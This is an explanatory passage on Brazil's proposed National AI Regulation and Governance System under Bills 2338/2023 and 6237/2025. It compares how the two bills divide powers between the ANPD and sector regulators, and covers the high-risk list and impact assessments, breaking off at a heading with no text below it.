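# Brazil's proposed National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA)

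## How the system came to be proposed, and why there are two bills

The National AI Regulation and Governance System (SIA, from the Portuguese *Sistema Nacional de Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial*) is a proposed network of public bodies that would regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Two bills pending in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, would create it in different forms. Bill 2338/2023 (the Senate bill), which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, regulates AI broadly, covering the rights of people affected by AI, the duties of those who build and use it, the penalties, and the bodies that would enforce the rules. Bill 6237/2025 (the government bill), which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent to Congress on 8 December 2025, deals mainly with the regulatory bodies.

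Under both bills, existing sector regulators would also oversee AI in their sectors, as the Central Bank would in banking. The ANPD, the federal data protection regulator, would write the rules that apply across sectors and regulate AI where no sector regulator exists.

The ANPD enforces the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018). It was originally called the National Data Protection Authority and is now the National Data Protection Agency. The LGPD requires companies and public bodies to have a legal ground for handling personal data, and it gives people the right to see, correct and in some cases delete the data an organisation holds on them. People can also request a review of fully automated decisions, such as credit scores, so the ANPD already has some role in AI. In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on a Senate draft, the ANPD argued that it was suited to regulating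 AI because it was created to protect a right that, like AI, extends across public and private life.

### Who would regulate, from one draft to the next

Brazil's first proposal for regulating AI was to leave it to existing sectoral regulators. Bill 21/2020, by the federal deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had ten articles, most of them principles and guidelines. The Chamber passed it in 2021. Article 8, as Gomes (2024) summarised it for the Senate in *Parecer*, left regulation to sectoral bodies with technical competence in the matter. The bill provided for no coordinator, and no body would have been responsible for AI used in activities without their own regulator. The approach had support from the federal audit court, the TCU, which reviewed the AI bills then in Congress and warned that excessive or premature regulation could hold back innovation. The court preferred rules that could change quickly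 with the technology.

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a bill to replace the Chamber's Bill 21/2020 and two Senate bills on the same subject. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. Between March and December 2022 the commission heard 54 speakers at twelve public hearings, held a two-day international seminar and received 103 written submissions. Its report was more than nine hundred pages long and ended with a draft bill, which Pacheco introduced largely unchanged in 2023 as Bill 2338/2023.

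Pacheco's text had 45 articles. It sorted AI systems by risk, gave rights to the people they affect, and provided for administrative penalties and a public database of high-risk systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents to a "competent authority", which would enforce the law. The text left the executive to designate that authority.

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to consider this bill together with all the others on the subject. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it and Senator Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur. After fourteen hearings with 83 speakers in the autumn of 2023, Gomes began to rewrite the text. His draft of April 2024 replaced the single unnamed authority with a system, the SIA, in which a coordinating authority would work alongside the sector regulators. By June his drafts named the ANPD as coordinator. The result combined the two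 earlier models. Sector regulators kept the role that Bill 21/2020 had given them, and the central authority of the 2023 text remained as a coordinator with its own area of responsibility.

Some senators opposed giving the competent authority full regulatory power over AI in activities without a sector regulator. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus each proposed deleting the provisions that did this, arguing that they overlapped and concentrated too much power in one body. An amendment by Marcos Rogério would have removed one of the same articles. Gomes went through the amendments one by one in *Complementação de Voto*, his last report to the committee. He kept the power but changed the wording, arguing that the power closed a gap and took nothing from any existing regulator. His reply is sound as far as it goes, because without some residual regulator the draft would have had the same weakness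 as Bill 21/2020, with duties on everyone but supervision only in some sectors.

Gomes rejected an amendment from Senator Laércio Oliveira that would have given employers' confederations three seats in the SIA, because the SIA was meant to coordinate public bodies and had no representative function. The government bill of 2025 would later include business and civil society in the system through an advisory committee. Gomes accepted part of another amendment, which would have required Congress to review the law after three years. In his version, the SIA would periodically study whether the law needed updating.

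The executive was meanwhile taking part in the negotiations. At the end of November 2024, an opinion article in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, complained that the government had earlier pressed for a more protective text and was now helping to dismantle it. The article called this strange at a time when Lula was calling for global AI governance at the G20, though this is an advocate's reading of the negotiations.

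The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate approved it on 10 December, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. By then senators had offered nearly 200 amendments. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the parties had agreed beforehand, so the committee vote was symbolic, without a roll call, and the bill went to the floor under urgent procedure. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

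### The defect of initiative

Each of these drafts was more specific than the last about which body would regulate AI, and that created a constitutional problem. Under Article 61 of Brazil's Constitution, only the President may introduce bills on certain subjects, including the creation of ministries and other bodies of the federal administration. The Supreme Court has read the rule to cover bills that change the structure of executive bodies or give them new duties. A law that breaks the rule has a *vício de iniciativa* (defect of initiative), meaning that the wrong person introduced it. The defect does not depend on the law's content, and the court's settled view is that the President's signature does not cure it.

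This rule also affected how the ANPD was created. The LGPD, as Congress passed it in 2018, included articles creating a data protection authority. President Michel Temer vetoed those articles for defect of initiative and signed the rest, which left the law without an authority to enforce it. A few months later he created the ANPD himself by provisional measure, a presidential decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress confirms it. Congress confirmed the measure in 2019.

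The Senate bill could have the same problem. A senator introduced it, and its SIA chapter names an executive agency as coordinator, gives new powers to that agency and the sector regulators, and creates a new council. Pacheco's original text was less open to this objection because it let the executive choose the authority. The objection does not apply to the rest of the Senate bill, since any member of Congress may propose rights for citizens and duties for companies. The damage would therefore probably be limited to the SIA chapter, which a President could veto or the Supreme Court could strike down after the law was in force. Either way, the obligations would remain, but nobody would clearly be entitled to enforce them. A court ruling would be worse because it could also put in doubt any rules and fines the ANPD had already issued.

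The straightforward remedy is for the President to introduce the institutional part himself. CGI.br (2026), a technical note published in January 2026 by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, explains the government bill this way, describing it as complementary to the Senate's and filed to avoid a defect of initiative. The committee has government, business, academic and civil society members and sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil. The ministers who proposed the bill made recognisably the same argument in their explanatory statement to Lula, reproduced with the bill by Marques Junior (2025), although they never used the term. Esther Dweck (management), Sidônio Palmeira (communications) and Ricardo Lewandowski (justice) noted that Bill 2338/2023 was moving through the Chamber and would place demands on the executive. They concluded that it was "necessary and timely" for the executive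 to initiate a bill on how to organise itself.

The government bill has only fourteen articles and could hardly work alone, although Baumert (2025), in *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*, called it a sweeping proposal to regulate AI. The ANPD would issue rules needed to meet "the obligations provided in this Law", but the bill places almost no obligations on developers or users of AI. Regulators could define "new" high-risk uses, though the bill lists no existing ones. They could also order an algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights), but the bill doesn't define the assessment or say who must carry one out without being ordered to. The Senate bill contains all of these missing provisions, and the government bill seems written to replace one chapter of it.

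The government's bill also changes the system the Senate had designed. The defect of initiative gave the executive a good legal reason to write its own SIA chapter, but the President could have cured the defect by sending Congress the Senate's chapter under his own signature. Instead, the government renamed the system the National System for the *Development*, Regulation and Governance of AI, keeping the same initials, and put a new body at its head. This body, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), is made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. Marques Junior, who sent the bill to the AI commission of a lawyers' institute for a legal opinion, noted that it alters what the Senate bill provides, though it is also fair to call it a complement.

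Deputies and senators may amend a bill that the President has introduced, provided their changes stay on its subject and do not add to public spending. They therefore have considerable room to move the design back towards the Senate's version or to combine the two.

### What the executive wants from regulation

The ministers' statement says the state should encourage AI to promote economic growth, social inclusion and national sovereignty, and should also curb the harm AI does. It presents the SIA as the way to coordinate both tasks. The ministers stressed that the bill would give regulatory powers over AI to existing sectoral authorities and would not create new authorities.

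This pairing of promotion and control is older than the bill. The Brazilian AI Strategy of 2021 had nine themes, one of which was legislation, regulation and ethical use. The science ministry began to revise the strategy at the end of 2023, and in July 2024 the government launched an investment plan, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), worth about R$23 billion up to 2028. The ministry published the final version in June 2025. The plan's fifth and last axis is "support for the regulatory and governance process of AI". In the 2024 version, that axis received about R$103 million, less than 0.5% of the total, while business innovation received nearly R$14 billion. One of its projects is the Brazilian AI Observatory, which is run by NIC.br, CGI.br's executive arm, and collects indicators on how the country uses AI.

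The ratio has limited significance because writing rules costs far less than building supercomputers. But the plan funds the study and support of regulation without setting up a regulator, so the executive's programme depends on Congress for that part. The government bill would link promotion and regulation by making the council at the head of the system responsible for both.

### In the Chamber

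The Chamber gave the Senate bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee's programme, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), had three stages: hearings and seminars, then a report, then debate and a vote. The first stage went more or less to schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that analysed the sessions, counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. The government bill arrived ten weeks after the last hearing, so the deputies held all twelve before they saw the executive's version of the SIA.

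Progress stopped at the second stage. In early June 2026 a vote looked close, and Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI among the main business of the coming week in Congress. Two days later the Speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate before going further, according to both Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* and Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026).

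Motta's caution makes sense given how Congress passes bills. When one house amends a bill that began in the other, the bill returns to the first house, which can accept the changes or restore its own text before the President receives it. The Senate would therefore have the final say on any changes the Chamber made to Bill 2338/2023. The Chamber would have the final say on the government bill, because the President's bills start there and the Senate reviews them. If the two houses disagreed about the SIA, each could end up with the final say over a different version of it.

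There was no agreement before the campaign. In mid-July Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October general elections, leaving companies with no general AI law to follow but immediately bound by the electoral court's strict rules on AI in campaigns. On 3 August Patrícia Blanco, who chairs Congress's advisory council on the media, told a hearing that the council was still waiting for the special committee's report, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

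On 1 October the Senate bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached for joint consideration. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) gave that figure but did not list the proposals, so it is unclear whether the government bill is one of them. No news of a committee report or a vote on either bill had appeared by early December 2026. That month the Chamber passed another technology bill, which is easy to confuse with these two because of headlines about regulating "big tech". It is a competition bill for digital markets, meant to stop large platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). It has gone to the Senate and does not create the SIA.

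The present Congress's last ordinary session ends on 22 December, and the deputies elected in October take their seats on 1 February 2027. Both bills should survive the change. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but its rules exempt bills that came from the Senate or that another branch of government introduced. The special committee, however, is temporary and will dissolve with the legislature. If Ribeiro's report has not reached a vote by then, the new Chamber will have to decide who takes up the work and how much of it to redo.

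## Which body would do what

Both bills divide the work between the ANPD and the existing sector regulators (sectoral authorities). They differ on who directs the ANPD and how far it could act inside another regulator's sector.

### The Senate bill: a coordinator without subordinates

Articles 45 to 49 of the Senate bill would make the ANPD the "competent authority" that coordinates the SIA. It would issue general rules on AI, including binding rules on what companies disclose about their use of AI, how they carry out algorithmic impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. It would sign agreements with other regulators on how to divide their work, receive anonymous complaints, and represent Brazil in international AI bodies under the executive's direction. Article 49 would also let it audit high-risk systems, without limiting that power to particular sectors.

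Article 47 would also give the ANPD full power to make rules for AI, inspect companies and punish them where an economic activity has no sectoral regulator.

The bill defines sectoral authorities as federal executive bodies that regulate a specific area of economic or government activity. Under Article 48, they would write and enforce rules for AI in their sectors and negotiate settlements with companies. Companies would send them impact assessments and reports of serious incidents. Their rules would have to be consistent with the ANPD's general rules, but no member of the SIA would be subordinate to another. The ANPD could therefore limit the content of AI rules written by Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, but it could not order Anatel to open an investigation or withdraw a fine.

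The bill would also create two other bodies. The ANPD would coordinate the Permanent Council for Regulatory Cooperation on AI (CRIA), a forum where it would work with sectoral authorities and civil society. The council would produce guidelines, suggest actions and carry out studies. The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (CECIA) would guide and "supervise" the development of AI on technical and scientific matters. The bill gives the committee no enforcement powers, despite the word "supervise", and leaves the details to later regulation.

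### The government bill: ministers at the top

The government bill, reproduced by Marques Junior, keeps the ANPD's general rules and residual role but puts the CBIA, the council of ministers, at the head of the system. The ministries on the council would be set by decree. The council would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sectoral authorities to carry out, set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral authorities, and make policy on innovation, digital sovereignty and the effects of AI on work. Before approving guidelines, it would have to consult the SIA's members, but their technical opinions would not be binding.

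In this bill, the acronym CRIA refers to a different body, the Committee on Regulation and Innovation in AI. Its members would come from civil society and business, especially organisations that adopt AI and people affected by AI.

| Body | Senate bill | Government bill |
|---|---|---|
| CBIA | Does not exist | Heads of up to five ministries and the ANPD; approves strategic guidelines |
| ANPD | Coordinates the SIA, writes general rules, acts as residual regulator | Writes general rules and acts as residual regulator, under CBIA guidelines |
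| Sectoral authorities | Write and enforce specific rules, within the ANPD's general rules | Same role, with CBIA guidelines to consider as well |
| CRIA | Forum for regulators and civil society, coordinated by the ANPD | Advisory committee of civil society and business |
| CECIA | Experts who guide and "supervise" AI development | Advisory committee of experts independent of the regulated sectors |

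The ministers would gain influence over the ANPD's priorities but not over individual cases, since nothing in the bill lets the CBIA cancel a fine or rewrite an ANPD rule. They could require the ANPD or a sectoral authority to review the high-risk list. Their guidelines would also govern when regulators may relax or waive companies' obligations, and a government that wants to build a national AI industry could use that power to press for exemptions. The CBIA would have up to six members, including the head of the ANPD, and would write its own rules of procedure.

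The government bill is unclear about how strictly the guidelines would bind regulators. Article 2 requires the ANPD and the sectoral authorities to "implement" them, while Article 8 requires regulators only to take them into account. The Senate bill defines the competent authority as a body with technical and decision-making autonomy. The government bill has no such phrase, so if the ANPD wanted to resist a guideline, it would have to rely on the agency's own governing legislation.

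The ANPD would also lose powers to the sectoral authorities. Under the government bill, each sectoral authority could audit high-risk systems in its own sector, and the ANPD could do so only as residual regulator. The powers to receive anonymous complaints and to change a system's risk classification would be divided the same way. The change matters most for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which companies in many sectors use. Every sectoral authority could designate such a model as having "material relevance", a term the bill does not define. One regulator could therefore designate a model sold to banks, hospitals and telephone companies while another did not.

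CGI.br's January 2026 note found that the ANPD would have similar duties in both designs, but that the CBIA would be the highest authority only in the government's. It said five ministries would join the ANPD on the council, although the bill sets five as the maximum. CGI.br welcomed both designs as collaborative and took no position on whether ministers should sit above the ANPD.

CGI.br's main request was a seat on CRIA. It matched each of the five functions that the government bill gives the advisory bodies with work that it or NIC.br already does, including surveys of AI use, the Brazilian AI Observatory, an annual internet forum that draws thousands of people, and courses on internet governance. It also noted that it has a seat on the national data protection council. This experience is relevant to an advisory committee, but less so to the Senate's CRIA, where regulators would coordinate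 their work. CGI.br used the government bill's terms to describe the membership of both versions of CRIA.

### A medical scanner and a hiring program

Suppose a company sells a program that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. Anvisa, the federal health surveillance agency, already regulates such software as a medical device, so it would be the obvious sectoral authority under either bill. It would write the specific rules and investigate if the program began to miss tumours. ANS, the agency for private health plans, would become involved if an insurer used the results to refuse treatment. The ANPD would also have a role because scans contain health data, which the LGPD treats as sensitive.

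These roles would overlap even on routine matters, such as how often the company must update its impact assessment. Article 25 of the Senate bill gives that decision to the ANPD in one paragraph and to the sectoral authority in the next. If the ANPD required an update every year and Anvisa only when the software changed, each could cite the bill in its favour. Article 48 makes specific rules subject to general ones, but Article 16 gives sectoral authorities precedence on the technical aspects of AI in their markets. The government bill is clearer here because it leaves this decision to the sectoral authority.

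Neither bill names anyone to settle such a dispute. The ANPD and Anvisa could sign an agreement or, under the Senate bill, discuss the matter in CRIA. Under the government bill, the CBIA could issue a guideline on how to divide the work. If the ANPD and Anvisa still disagreed, they could go to the AGU, the federal executive's legal office, which already mediates disputes between federal bodies. If mediation fails, the Attorney General decides the legal question. The company could also go to court.

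It is less clear whether any sectoral authority covers a program that ranks job applicants. The Labour Ministry enforces employment law across all industries rather than regulating one sector. Article 58 of the Senate bill names the ministry separately from the sectoral authorities when it calls for guidelines on AI and work, so the drafters probably did not count the ministry as one. On that reading, if a supermarket chain used the program, the ANPD would supervise it as residual regulator.

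It is harder to say who would supervise a hiring program if the employer is a bank. Banking has a regulator, so on a literal reading of Article 47 the ANPD would have no residual power. But Article 48 limits the Central Bank to its existing legal powers, which concern the financial system and not recruitment. Gomes favoured the literal reading, writing in his committee report of 3 December 2024 that the ANPD would act only if the economic activity had no sectoral authority. The ministers behind the government bill described the residual role more broadly, as covering areas that no other public body regulates "in a specialised way". Their reading suits hiring better, because otherwise the same program would have a supervisor in a supermarket but not in a bank. Under the government bill, a decree would list the sectoral authorities, and it could solve the problem by including the Labour Ministry.

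### Palma's case for a network of regulators

*Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), by the administrative law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, examines these overlaps in the Senate bill. Data Privacy Brasil commissioned the opinion and asked her five questions, mostly about how the ANPD and the sectoral authorities should share power. Palma also proposed amendments to the bill, which she already considered excellent. She was therefore trying to make the Senate's design work and did not compare it with the government's.

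Palma rejected a single "super agency". She argued that no one body could have the knowledge or the budget to regulate uses of AI as varied as monitoring dams, analysing medical tests and managing motorway traffic. Companies would also have a strong incentive to bend such an agency to their own interests. Existing regulators know their industries, can follow changes more closely and already have staff and procedures. A new agency would need legislation, money and public recruitment examinations before it could start.

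This is a good argument against having one body write every rule. It is weaker evidence that the existing regulators are ready, because an agency that understands dams may know little about machine learning. Palma thought Anatel was fully able to regulate AI, but acknowledged that some other regulators were still building their capacity.

She then sorted the bill's powers by who may use them:

- **Reserved powers** belong to one side only. The ANPD alone would set the procedure by which people obtain an explanation of an AI decision, for example, and sectoral authorities alone would receive reports of serious incidents.
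- **Common powers** belong to both sides, and each may act without the other. Both could run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems for a limited time under relaxed rules.
- **Shared powers** belong to the ANPD, which must use them "in collaboration" with the rest of the SIA. They include deciding when a company may carry out a simplified impact assessment.

Palma found that the ANPD's reserved power to issue "general rules" has no clear limit, because the bill never defines the term. The agency could call a detailed rule general and so take over a sectoral authority's work. She proposed limiting the power to cases specified by law, the exercise of the rights in the bill, safeguards against serious risks, and coordination of the SIA. This would help, though "safeguards" could also become a broad category.

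If regulators had common powers, companies could choose the most lenient one. For example, if the ANPD and a sectoral authority both offered sandboxes, a company could apply to whichever had the easier conditions. Palma would limit the ANPD's sandboxes mainly to high-risk or cross-sector systems and to activities without a regulator.

The bill calls for "collaboration" on shared powers but does not say whether the ANPD may issue a rule when a sectoral authority objects or fails to reply. Palma thought it should be able to, since requiring everyone's consent would paralyse the system, and suggested defining collaboration as non-binding. The government bill takes the same approach, in that the ANPD would have to consult the SIA before issuing general rules and publish its analysis of the replies, but could then decide alone.

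Palma distinguished these arrangements from a few *joint* powers, such as joint investigations of high-risk systems, which require the ANPD and the sectoral authorities to agree.

Palma defended having a residual regulator because the bill leaves no economic activity unregulated. Without one, she argued, a government could free an industry from AI rules by abolishing its regulator. But she advised dropping the term "residual regulator", which has no established meaning in Brazilian public law. She also worried that the volume of work could exceed the ANPD's capacity, leaving some activities unsupervised in practice. She suggested that the ANPD encourage the creation of new sectoral authorities to take over some of these activities.

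Her first remedy for poor coordination is a unified agenda, a public web page listing every AI rule that SIA members are preparing. Other members could comment when work on a rule began and again after the public consultation. Two regulators working on the same subject could merge their procedures and issue one rule. The agenda would probably do the most good for the least effort, because regulators would discover conflicts before companies had to comply with contradictory rules.

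The second remedy is a simpler form of the "coordinated decision", a procedure that Brazil added to its administrative law in 2021. It allows three or more public bodies to decide a matter together, but Palma knew of no case in which anyone had used it. This may be because it requires at least three bodies and excludes cases about penalties. Her version would work with two regulators and consist of a structured discussion, whose minutes they would have to consider when giving reasons for their rules.

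For conflicts that these steps don't resolve, Palma supported an appeal that would suspend the disputed rule. A sectoral authority could challenge an ANPD rule that was not truly general or that harmed its sector. The ANPD could challenge a sectoral rule that contradicted its general rules or broke an agreement. If the appeal failed, the dispute would go to one of the AGU's chambers. This process would fill the gap in the Anvisa example, but a sectoral authority could also use the appeal to delay rules it disliked. Palma drafted articles for the unified agenda and the coordinated decision but not for the appeal, so Congress would still have to settle the appeal's deadlines and effects.

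### Codes, self-regulators and certificates

The Senate bill also lets companies do some of the regulating. The Senate committee held a hearing on this in September 2024. According to the Senate's record, the five speakers included representatives of the National Confederation of Industry and a Washington technology trade association.

Companies could write codes of good practice, alone or through associations. Sectoral authorities would approve codes in their sectors, and the ANPD would approve those for general-purpose AI. A code would bind the companies that adopted it but would not replace the law. A regulator could treat following a code as a sign of good faith when deciding on a penalty.

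Article 41 would let companies form associations to regulate their members. These associations could enforce their rules on members, but state regulators would keep their own powers. Palma wanted to go further and treat self-regulators as sectoral authorities for the purposes of Article 47, if the ANPD authorised and supervised them. The ANPD would then have fewer activities to regulate directly. The drawback is that an industry's own association would become the main supervisor where no independent public regulator exists.

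The ANPD and the sectoral authorities could accredit outside organisations to classify a system's risk or check whether a company has the required safeguards. They could also make agreements with foreign accreditation bodies to make it easier for Brazil to recognise assessments done abroad. This certification would help a company show that it had complied, but the ANPD could still audit the system.

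The government bill encourages self-regulation and certification without setting out how either would work. It would also let sectoral regulators require high-risk uses to have a qualified professional who takes technical responsibility for the system. Anvisa could make this a condition for selling the scan-reading program, though the manufacturer would remain liable for any harm. It is doubtful that the ANPD could demand the same of the hiring program, because the article gives this power to sectoral regulators and mentions the residual regulator only as a partner in setting the qualifications.

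### AI rules outside the SIA

Some public bodies that already regulate AI would stay outside the SIA. Both bills build the system around federal executive bodies, which excludes the courts. The most important court for AI companies is the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs elections and writes the rules for campaigns. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes in campaign advertising and required campaigns to label other AI-generated material. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose the office.

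The court updated these rules in March 2026 for that year's general elections. It banned new AI-generated content showing candidates between 72 hours before the vote and 24 hours after it, and prohibited AI services from recommending candidates to users. A chatbot company would therefore answer to the TSE during a campaign, regardless of the ANPD's general rules. The TSE and the ANPD have worked together on a guide to data protection in elections without a common superior.

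The judiciary also regulates its own use of AI. The National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, replaced its 2020 rules with a broader resolution in March 2025. Courts must classify their AI systems by risk and keep them under human supervision, and judges remain responsible for decisions they prepare with AI. A national committee within the judiciary oversees the rules.

The federal administration has so far relied largely on guidance, including advice for civil servants on generative AI. The Senate bill would have the executive set minimum transparency standards for AI in federal bodies and monitor compliance itself. Palma recommended that the President issue the standards by decree, to avoid disputes over which body was responsible. The government bill would have the ANPD monitor high-risk systems and allow it to ask public bodies what data they used to train those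 systems. The ANPD could then issue recommendations to ministries, including those whose heads sit above it on the CBIA.

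## What the system would supervise and how it would punish violations

Most duties in the Senate bill depend on how people use an AI system, not on its underlying technology. The bill prohibits some uses, imposes extra duties on a list of high-risk ones, and requires little of the rest. The Senate adopted the text that Gomes presented on 3 December 2024, with the changes he read to the committee two days later and one wording change to Article 44, according to Senado Federal. Gomes relaxed several duties late in the process, so summaries of earlier drafts can mislead.

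If a software company sold a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants, the bill would treat the software company as the developer and the chain as the deployer (*aplicador*). If the ANPD supervised this case as residual regulator, it would presumably also carry out the tasks that the bill gives to "the sectoral authority".

### From self-assessment to the high-risk list

Before selling or using the program, either company could carry out a preliminary assessment, a short self-assessment that classifies the system's risk. Article 12 treats this as a voluntary good practice. Pacheco's original text, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), required it for every system, but Gomes removed the requirement to encourage economic freedom. A company that does the assessment could receive a lighter penalty if it later breaks the law,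 and priority when it seeks certification.

Skipping the assessment would not exempt anyone from the high-risk duties, which depend on how the system is used. The ANPD could also reclassify a system after notifying the company and hearing its defence, and could order a full impact assessment if it gave reasons. Article 25 requires developers of high-risk systems to share their preliminary assessments with the regulator, although Article 12 lets most of them skip the assessment. The Article 25 requirement looks like a remnant of the version that made these assessments compulsory.

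Article 13 prohibits "excessive risk" systems. It bans systems meant to induce people to harm themselves or others, including by exploiting their vulnerabilities, and systems meant to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that use personality or past behaviour to assess the risk that someone will commit an offence. Public bodies may not give people a universal score that illegitimately or disproportionately determines their access to services. Developers must take steps to stop others from using their systems in prohibited ways.

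A supermarket may use a program to rank job applicants by experience and test results. But if it asked for a score predicting which applicants would steal from the tills, the program would probably fall under the ban on assessing the risk of crime, which is not limited to the police. The bill is inconsistent, because Article 14 lists systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals as high-risk rather than banned. The same government system could therefore be both prohibited and permitted with safeguards.

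Article 13 also bans autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, but the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) proposed making that exemption subject to due process and the principles of the law.

The last prohibition covers real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, such as live facial recognition in a station. It has four exceptions:

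- criminal investigations and prosecutions, with prior authorisation from a judge, reasonable evidence against the suspect and no other way to obtain the proof, and not for minor offences;
- searches for crime victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- people caught committing a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
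- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictive court orders.

The exception for warrants could permit a great deal of surveillance, because police will always have warrants to enforce, and finding one wanted person by camera means scanning everyone who walks past. However, the bill requires each use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review the match.

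If a use is not prohibited, the companies turn to the high-risk list in Article 14. In shortened form, it covers:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity;
- selecting, assessing and monitoring students;
- recruiting, evaluating, promoting and dismissing workers;
- deciding who receives essential public or private services;
- prioritising calls to emergency services;
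- helping judges investigate facts and apply the law;
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
- helping with medical diagnoses and procedures;
- police analysis of large datasets to find behavioural patterns;
- assessing evidence and predicting offences in administrative investigations;
- recognising emotions from biometric data;
- immigration and border control.

Several entries have conditions. Medical AI, for example, is high-risk only if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. A general exception also excludes systems that do not influence a decision or that perform a narrow processing task. A tool that converts CVs to a standard format would probably qualify, but the ranking program would not, because it influences whom the supermarket interviews.

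Pacheco's list included credit scoring, but the Senate's does not name it. It could still fall under essential private services if regulators count credit as one. Gomes also removed internet platforms' systems from the list in his December text, calling the entry too generic and citing freedom of expression.

### Who could change the list

Regulators could add a use to the high-risk list if it met at least one of the criteria in Article 15, after weighing the likelihood and severity of harm. The criteria include the potential for serious harm or discrimination, how reversible the damage is, how difficult the system is to audit, and its effects on children. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis (a study of a rule's likely costs and benefits) before a use is added.

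Sectoral authorities would also define what counts as high-risk within each existing category, such as recruitment, and the ANPD would publish the combined list. A company that thought its system did not belong on the list could submit a reasoned petition with its preliminary assessment.

Businesses object to an open list because it makes their obligations hard to predict. A company could design and sell a product as low-risk, and a regulator could later add its use to the list and require new tests and documents. Gomes partly accepted an amendment from Senator Mecias de Jesus that addressed regulators' discretion. His text requires regulators to hear the affected industries, explain the legal consequences of a new classification, and give companies a transition period.

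However, Gomes refused to close the list, arguing that a fixed list would soon fall behind new uses and give companies with equally risky but unlisted products an unfair advantage. The Senate's experience supports him. When Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed rules for interactive AI, Gomes postponed the subject because the technology was changing so quickly. Some business groups still supported the text. At the committee's vote, Gomes thanked the bankers' federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp for their support, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

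The weaker part of the design is that a regulator could list a use for meeting just one criterion. One such criterion is that the use significantly affects people from a "vulnerable group", a term the bill doesn't define, although it does define vulnerability. Data Privacy Brasil proposed a definition covering people at greater risk of disproportionate harm because of characteristics such as age, disability, race or income.

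At the last moment, the senators removed a criterion covering uses that threatened the integrity of information, freedom of expression or the democratic process. Gomes had defended it on 3 December, noting that the UN and the G20 had adopted similar language, but he deleted it two days later, citing free expression. He also added Article 77 to prevent the law from restricting speech. The Chamber of Deputies' summary of the bill, *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, lists online content moderation among the activities the law would not cover.

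The government bill would keep the list of high-risk uses open to additions. Article 7 sets criteria for new uses and requires a regulatory impact analysis and consultation. The main change is that the CBIA could demand a review. Ministers could use this power to put a controversial use on a regulator's agenda or to make the regulator reconsider one that industry wanted removed.

### The impact assessment

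Because recruitment is on the list, the hiring program would need an algorithmic impact assessment before it reached the market. Under Article 25, the assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures taken to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The developer might compare how often the program recommends men and women with similar qualifications, then describe what it changed to reduce any gap. The bill does not prescribe a test or an acceptable error rate.

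The developer would send the assessment to the ANPD and update it throughout the system's life, at least after significant changes. It could combine the assessment with the data protection impact report that the LGPD sometimes requires. The conclusions, except for trade secrets, would go into a public database. Later regulation would settle the detailed contents, the schedule for updates, when a shorter version is enough, and when the public must take part. Data Privacy Brasil wants to remove sectoral authorities' power to regulate the procedure, which would end their overlap with the ANPD on this point.

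It is less clear whether the supermarket would need its own assessment. Article 25 requires one from a developer or deployer that puts a high-risk system on the market, according to its role. The supermarket only uses a program it bought, so it could argue that the software company's assessment is enough. But a developer cannot know how each customer will use the rankings or how many applicants a recruiter will look at. The regulations would need to specify what a deployer must add to the developer's assessment.

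Article 18 would in any case also require the chain to document how it uses the program, test the results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination, and record how much human supervision there was. The developer would have to run its own tests, keep records, and give customers the information they need to comply. If the chain substantially modified the program or changed its purpose, it would legally become a developer. Three amendments would have excluded a change of purpose alone from this rule, but Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can change the level of risk.

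The bill requires public bodies, and companies that run public services, to stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in its assessment. It has no equivalent rule for other private companies, so the ANPD would have to intervene to keep such a system off the market.

### What a rejected applicant could demand

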